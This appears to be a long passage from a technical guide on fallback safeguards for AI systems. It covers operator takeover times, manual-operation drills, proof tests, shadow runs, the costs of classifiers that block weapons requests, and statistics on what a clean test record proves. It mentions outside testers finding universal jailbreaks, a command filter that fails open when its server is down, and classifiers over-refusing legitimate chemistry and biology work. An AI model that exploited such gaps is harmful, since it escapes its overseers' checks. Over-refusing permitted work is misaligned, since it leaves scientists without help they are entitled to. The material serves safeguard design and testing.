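Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the whole fall was due to lost skill, doctors working without AI would miss an adenoma in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

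The study was observational, though, and something else may have changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The bottom row of the table also shows that doctors using the AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had found alone a few months earlier. Since such systems usually raise detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study adjusted for differences such as age and sex and still found a fall in detection, but it could adjust only for differences that had been recorded.

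Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised for years. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the AI to mark something, a change in attention that might reverse quickly. Whatever the cause, a patient examined while the AI is out of order is affected the same way. A hospital that uses these systems has good reason to track detection without AI separately, and to schedule enough unassisted examinations to do so.

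Operators get less practice at working without an AI system as it becomes more reliable. If a plant's controller fails once in two years and five teams share the shifts, each team will face a real failure about once in ten years. Many operators will have changed jobs before they face one.

### How long a takeover takes

The best measurements of takeover times come from automated driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds between the car's request or the hazard and the driver's response. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or other device, and responded faster when the situation was urgent.

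The average takeover time is the wrong figure to design a safeguard around, because about half of all drivers may be slower. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 20 m/s, a car would travel between 40 and 520 m in that time.

Drivers can also hold the wheel without being in control of the car. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers who had been looking away from the road took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A designer who allows ten seconds for a handover should therefore expect some drivers not to have responded by then, and many others to be steering badly. The car needs its own way to reach a safe state in the meantime, such as the simple backup controllers described earlier.

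These figures come mostly from simulators, where nobody gets hurt, and a control room works on a different timescale. But control-room operators can also respond well before they regain control. For example, an operator can acknowledge an alarm in two seconds but need ten minutes to understand what the column is doing.

### When every car asks for help at once

Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco drive themselves but can send a question to remote staff when they encounter something unusual. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of the city, including many traffic lights. The cars' software correctly treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some cars first requested confirmation from remote staff.

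Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but their requests for confirmation came in a concentrated spike and the staff fell behind. Cars waiting in the road for an answer added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service. It then announced that it would give the cars more information about power cuts so they could decide with less help.

The fallback was overloaded because one event made many cars need help at once. In an invented example, 500 cars each send two questions an hour, and each question takes a person 30 seconds to answer. One person can answer 120 an hour, so nine people can handle the usual 1,000. The company employs 15 to be safe. During a power cut, each car sends ten questions an hour, 5,000 in total. The 15 people can answer only 1,800, so the queue grows by 3,200 an hour.

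Fifteen people seemed more than enough for average demand, but the company would have needed 42 during the power cut. It could instead have taken some cars off the road as soon as the queue began to grow. An organisation that relies on people as its fallback has to plan for the worst hour it can foresee and decide beforehand which work to drop.

### A drill without the AI

A drill can show whether operators are ready to take over from an AI system. The plan below is for an invented plant where an AI controller adjusts 12 valves. Without the controller, operators must adjust each valve by hand every 12 minutes, and each adjustment takes two minutes. An operator with four valves spends eight of every 12 minutes adjusting them and has four left for alarms, so the plant needs three operators.

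| What the plan has to settle | Entry for this plant |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The AI stops sending commands, or an independent gauge contradicts the reading it acts on |
| Authority | Any operator may stop the AI; only the plant manager may restart it |
| Time to safe manual control | At most 15 minutes, because the levels reach their shutdown limits after 25 |
| Staff needed | Three operators with four valves each |
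| Work that must stop | At night, when only two operators are present, the section served by the other four valves |
| Conditions for restoring the AI | The cause is known and repaired, the AI has the current settings, and its advice has matched the operators' decisions for one full shift |

A drill uncovers problems like the one in the night-shift entry, where the plant has enough trained people on paper but a third of them are asleep at home.

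Teams should do their first drills on a simulator, because a drill on the real unit could cause the accident it is meant to prepare for. Once they can run the simulated plant without the AI, the manager can switch it off on the real unit, at a quiet time and with every automatic shutdown in service. The manager should set a level at which the drill ends and the unit shuts down. It is best not to tell the shift the exact hour, because operators who expect a failure will already be watching the trends.

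Every team should practise running the unit without the AI and record how long it takes for the levels to become steady. The plan should use the slowest team's time. If that team needs 30 minutes and only 25 are available, more training may help, but it would be safer to make the unit reduce its output automatically whenever the AI stops, because that would give the operators more time on every shift.

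Short drills miss some problems, because an office may manage for two hours by postponing everything difficult, and a hospital ward may have enough paper forms for one evening. For organisations that depend on AI around the clock, a 72-hour test is a reasonable proposal. It covers nine eight-hour shifts, so it would expose night-time gaps, staff fatigue and handover mistakes. The length is a judgement not based on any experiment, and a service that can't safely run by hand for three days should start with a much shorter test.

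A long test would also reveal the backlog. Suppose people can do 70% of the work that the AI normally does. After 72 hours, about 22 hours' worth of the AI's normal work is waiting. If the AI returns with 10% spare capacity, it will need about nine days to catch up. A second failure during that time would be harder to handle than the first.

Switching the AI back on is another handover and needs the same care, because the operators have changed settings and made promises to customers that the AI system has no record of. In the plant, the controller should at first only make suggestions, which the operators compare with what they would do. A purchasing agent stopped in an emergency should return with new credentials and a lower spending limit. If nobody has found out why it went wrong, it should be allowed to prepare orders but not to send them.

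## Testing the safeguard and working out whether it is worth its cost

A drill shows whether people can do the AI system's work by hand, but it doesn't test the rest of the safeguard. The valve on the pressure trip may have seized, a filter on an agent's commands may stop checking when its server is busy, and a manager may approve every request. Each of these faults needs its own test. It makes sense to test the equipment alone first and finish by testing equipment and people together in daily use.

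### From the sensor to the safe state

A *proof test* of the trip on the steam-heated vessel applies real pressure to the sensor and checks that the steam shuts off. The technician closes the sensor's connection to the vessel and raises the pressure on the sensor with a hand pump. The trip should act at its limit of 11 bar, and the steam flow should fall to zero within the time the design allows. The technician then reopens the connection and a second person checks it, because a trip that has just passed its test still won't work if its sensor is closed off from the vessel. Nobody should clean or grease the valve beforehand, because the test has to show whether the trip would have worked in the condition it was already in.

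A trip can pass every annual test and still miss its reliability target if the tests cover only the sensor and the electronics. Operators may be tempted to leave out the valve because closing it interrupts production. Suppose half of the trip's hidden faults are in the valve, and the valve moves only at major shutdowns ten years apart. By the earlier formula, the sensor and electronics contribute 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005 to the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), and the valve contributes 0.01 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.05. The total is 0.055, nearly three times the target of 0.02.

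The next test is *fault injection*, which means breaking something on purpose to see what the safeguard does. Engineers can freeze the AI controller's pressure reading at 8 bar, cut the power to the trip or disconnect the network. If the safeguard is a filter that checks an agent's commands, the most revealing test may be to switch off the filter's own server. The agent's next command should wait or fail, but it will run if the program treats a missing reply as approval. Engineers should try this with dummy accounts.

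### Deciding without acting

Before a safeguard interrupts real work, its owner can run it without letting it block anything and log what it would have done. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a shadow run at Anthropic, using a system that blocks requests and answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 and flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those may have deserved a refusal, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of requests.

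A shadow run measures needless activations well because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. It is a poor test for misses because a month of traffic may contain few harmful requests, and nobody knows which ones went unflagged. It also can't show how people will behave once the safeguard starts blocking them.

The owner should test the safeguard in the conditions where a false activation is most likely. For Auto GCAS, that means testing it in low flight. NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* (2019) describes a test flight through West Virginia, as low as pilots fly in service, to confirm that the software gave no false warnings.

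### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Real bombs are so rare in passengers' bags that ordinary work can't show whether a screener would spot one. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real bag:

1. The software plants an item in 1% to 4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen shows at once whether the item was planted. If it was, it disappears, and the screener examines the bag again without it.
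3. The software records each planted item as found or missed. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they can go back to work.

Planting also changes the job. People are worse at finding rare targets than common ones, and planted items make targets less rare.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to find the real items, so the planted images give some measure of how well screeners detect real ones.

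But the screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images. Their PFD was therefore 0.21, about twice the usual 0.1 for an operator answering an alarm. The airport chose the items and how to hide them, so the PFD could be higher or lower for real smugglers.

The gap may be partly because many planted images are too easy to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay openly on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a proper bag. Screeners could also learn to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons.

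Judging one person takes many planted items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a rough ranking, but a score with consequences for the screener needed more than 200 on average. The number needed rose over the four years because most screeners came to score close to the maximum. They may have become more skilled or remembered the images, and the records can't show which.

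The testing programme also needs protection. A US government audit, *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999), found that the aviation regulator had no controls over the use of the programme's restricted passwords and had given too little guidance on the programme's settings.

The same method would suit a manager who approves orders from the purchasing agent described earlier. The Anthropic trial with planted commands tested each person once, whereas a continuing programme would show whether approval becomes a habit. If the manager sees 20 requests a week and 3% are planted, the manager will see about 31 planted requests a year. That is enough to identify a manager who approves everything, but probably too few to compare two careful ones. The payment service must cancel every planted order, even if the manager approves it.

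### Demands during a bypass

The last measurement is the share of demands that arrive during a bypass. To find it, someone has to compare the bypass log with the pressure record from daily use. Real demands on the vessel come only once in two years, far too rarely to estimate this share, but the owner can instead count milder events, such as the pressure rising above 10 bar.

If small pressure rises happen 40 times a year and 16 of them fall in bypass hours, the share of real demands on the safeguard that fall in those hours may well be near 40% too. The estimate is rough because small pressure rises may have different causes from dangerous ones.

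### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard has met n demands without a failure. If its true PFD is p and the demands are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 30 demands without a failure, the safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) could still be 0.1. Showing that it is below 0.01 takes about 300 demands without a failure, and considerably more if the safeguard fails even once.

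| PFD to show at 95% confidence | Demands needed with no failure | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.02 | 149 | 236 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

With one proof test a year, the vessel's owner would need 149 years to show that the trip meets its target of 0.02. The owner therefore has to rely on failure records from many similar trips and on the reasons for believing this one is no worse.

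Repeating the test 149 times in one afternoon won't help, because the first closure may free a sticking valve, and the other 148 would then show only that the valve can move again just after it has moved. Similarly, testing a filter with 300 versions of the same dangerous command is close to testing it once. The 1,670 failure-free test pull-ups of Auto GCAS are much better evidence. If they were independent, they support a PFD below about 0.002, but only in conditions like those the test pilots flew in.

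The rule also applies to needless activations. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that an experimental version for light aircraft caused little nuisance in 61.3 hours of flight. Even if it had never activated needlessly, the trial could not have ruled out a rate of about one needless activation every 20 hours.

The calculation is unreliable when someone is looking for a weak spot, because an attacker needs to find only one method that works and can then reuse it. Anthropic paid outside testers to attack an earlier version of its weapons classifier and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguard that works for most dangerous questions. In 569,000 attempts they found none that drew out all eight test answers in full detail. Dividing 3 by 569,000 would suggest a chance of about five in a million.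 Yet Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with much effort and automated tools.

### What to retest after a model update

An update to the AI controller doesn't affect an independent steam valve, so the last proof test still counts. Much of the other evidence may be out of date:

| What the update may change | What to check again |
|---|---|
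| How often the AI causes a demand | The risk calculation, and the number of demands in the first months |
| How quickly it can create a hazard | The trigger's margins, such as the hardest acceleration a braking monitor allows for |
| What it can reach | Every login and token it could find, and every route around the safeguard |
| The kinds of mistakes it makes | The checker's misses on the new model's own mistakes, and its false blocks in a shadow run |
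| How it works internally | Any safeguard that reads the model's internal signals |
| How it behaves in normal operation | Whether operators can still recognise a failure and take over |

The entry on internal signals applies to Anthropic's newest classifier system. Its first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the conversation is harmful. The probe needs almost no extra computing because the model has already produced that activity. But it depends on the signals of one particular model, so engineers have to prepare and test a new probe when the model changes. The system therefore saves computing partly by giving up some independence from the model it checks. The second stage is a separate model, but it examines only what the probe passes on.

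### What a safeguard costs

The price of the equipment is often the smallest part of the cost.

| Cost | Pressure trip | Filter on an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A sensor, wiring and a valve | A separate account and a place to run the filter |
| Computing | Almost none | A second model that examines the commands |
| Delay | None until it trips | At three seconds a command, 15 minutes for 300 commands |
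| Spurious trips | Lost production and a restart | An agent that stops until someone is available |
| Refused legitimate work | A start-up that needs a brief pressure peak | Harmless commands or answers that the filter blocks |
| Testing and training | Technicians' time and interrupted production | Test cases, planted commands and reviewers' time |

The extra computing that safeguards for language models need can fall quickly. According to *Exstill* (2026), the first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and the company later estimated the overhead at roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the computing needs of four designs, using an older pair of classifiers, one for questions and one for answers, as the 100% baseline.

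| Design | Computing cost relative to the older pair | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

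The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' compute, not the model's. If the older pair added 23.7% to the model's compute, the newest design adds about 0.8%, which agrees with the later estimate. Most of the saving comes from running the expensive classifier on only about 5.5% of the traffic. The weakness rates for the last three designs are based on two, five and one discovered weaknesses, respectively, so they are too uncertain to rank those designs.

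OpenAI gives no such figure for GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful released model. According to *Exstill*, the company describes the cost of monitoring Astra's use of tools as significant. OpenAI also sometimes runs a slower safety model in parallel with the conversation to avoid delaying users, but a verdict that arrives after the answer can't prevent the harm from that answer.

A safeguard with a low average refusal rate may go unnoticed by most customers but make the system nearly unusable for a few, such as chemists with difficult questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% of those in a harder one. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer questions, so a company can reduce false refusals by spending more on computing.

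*BioFirewall* (2026) reports a similar burden on biologists. When researchers asked models to screen biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of 100 harmless ones, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Such refusals may come from the model's own training as well as from a separate classifier, so fallback safeguards may not be responsible for all of them.

### What Auto GCAS saves

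The US Air Force began research on Auto GCAS in 1984 and put it into service 30 years later. *Symposium presents case study in saving lives* (Mayer, 2010) reports that by 2010, flights into the ground had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people. One general told the symposium that the system would save hundreds of aircraft and billions of dollars across three types of fighter, and another said it would save far more than it cost. FlightGlobal's *Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS* credits the expected savings with persuading the Pentagon.

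Mayer does not give the programme's cost or a calculation behind the forecast, and "hundreds of aircraft" looks high. The F-16 fleet lost about 2.8 aircraft a year in this way, so preventing 98% of the losses would take more than 70 years to save 200 aircraft. The Air Force Test Center's page *March 8, 2011* gives a later estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 collisions over the life of the F-35 fleet.

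The results so far still make the investment look good. Assuming an F-16 is worth $30 million, the 11 aircraft that AFRL counts as saved are worth $330 million. If the programme cost less than that, it has paid for itself, even without counting the value of the 12 pilots' lives.

### The pressure trip in dollars

The money values in this example are assumed. As before, a trip that nobody bypasses reduces bursts from 0.005 to 0.00005 a year. If a burst costs $50 million, the trip saves on average

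(0.005 − 0.00005) × $50 million = $247,500 a year

The trip also shuts the plant down needlessly once every five years. Each needless shutdown costs $200,000, so the average cost is 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000 a year. Equipment, testing and training add $35,000.

| Share of demands during bypass | Bursts a year | Compared with the tolerable 0.0001 | Average saving a year | Saving after $75,000 of costs |
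|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | Half | $247,500 | $172,500 |
| 5% | 0.0003 | Three times | About $235,000 | About $160,000 |
| 40% | 0.002 | 20 times | About $148,500 | About $73,500 |

The trip is a good investment in every row, but it meets the safety target only in the first. The average saving can be large even when the target is missed, because the first part of the risk reduction is worth the most money. Even a trip that failed half the time would save about $124,000 a year. Ending the bypasses in the 5% case would add only about $12,000, so an owner who paid $20,000 a year to end them would lose money. But the target exists to limit the danger to the people near the vessel, and they are in three times as much danger as the owner has agreed to tolerate.

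The owner is unlikely to discover the mistake through experience. If 40% of demands occur while the safeguard is bypassed, the chance of a burst in 30 years is about 6%. Most owners who ran a vessel this way would retire without an accident and believe their precautions had been adequate.

The vessel may also need the trip to meet the target even when the trip costs more than it saves. If the AI controller caused overpressure only once in 20 years, the vessel would burst 0.0005 times a year without the trip, which is still five times the target. The trip would then save less than $25,000 a year, not enough to cover the cost of its spurious shutdowns, but the vessel would still need it or something equally effective. The owner should therefore first find the options that meet the target and then use the cost calculation to choose among them.

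Spurious trips affect the result more than almost anything else. One needless shutdown a month would cost $2.4 million a year, nearly ten times what the trip saves. At that rate, a more reliable sensor could easily pay for itself and would remove a strong motive for bypassing the trip.

### Who pays and who benefits

The calculation so far adds everyone's costs together. Suppose the owner would bear only $10 million of the $50 million, and insurers, injured workers and neighbours would bear the rest. The owner's share of the saving is $49,500 a year, $25,500 less than the trip costs. A purely commercial owner would not install the trip, though everyone together gains $172,500 a year. This is a good reason for regulators to set the tolerable frequency and for insurers to charge less for a vessel with a working trip.

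The Air Force pays for Auto GCAS but also for lost aircraft and new pilots, so its choice is simpler than that of private owners of light aircraft. Private owners must buy the system themselves, and LeClair and colleagues list cost, regulation and technical limits as past barriers to its use. They propose connecting it to autopilots that regulators have already approved, which should make it cheaper.

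The developer pays for the computing needed to run a classifier that blocks weapons requests, while the public gets most of the benefit. The classifier also blocks some legitimate work by chemists and biologists, and a competitor without one can offer a faster and less restrictive product. If only careful developers use classifiers, they are at a commercial disadvantage, which gives them a reason to weaken the safeguard. A rule that applies to all developers would remove that disadvantage. The developer can also reduce the burden on scientists by offering a less restrictive version to those whose identity and work it has checked.

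Costs and benefits can also be badly matched within a single company. At the plant, a spurious trip reduces the output of the shift on duty, while a prevented burst appears in nobody's results. This gives a supervisor with a weekly target a reason to bridge the switch. The plant can reduce that incentive by counting lost production from trips against the whole site and leaving those hours out of the shift's target.
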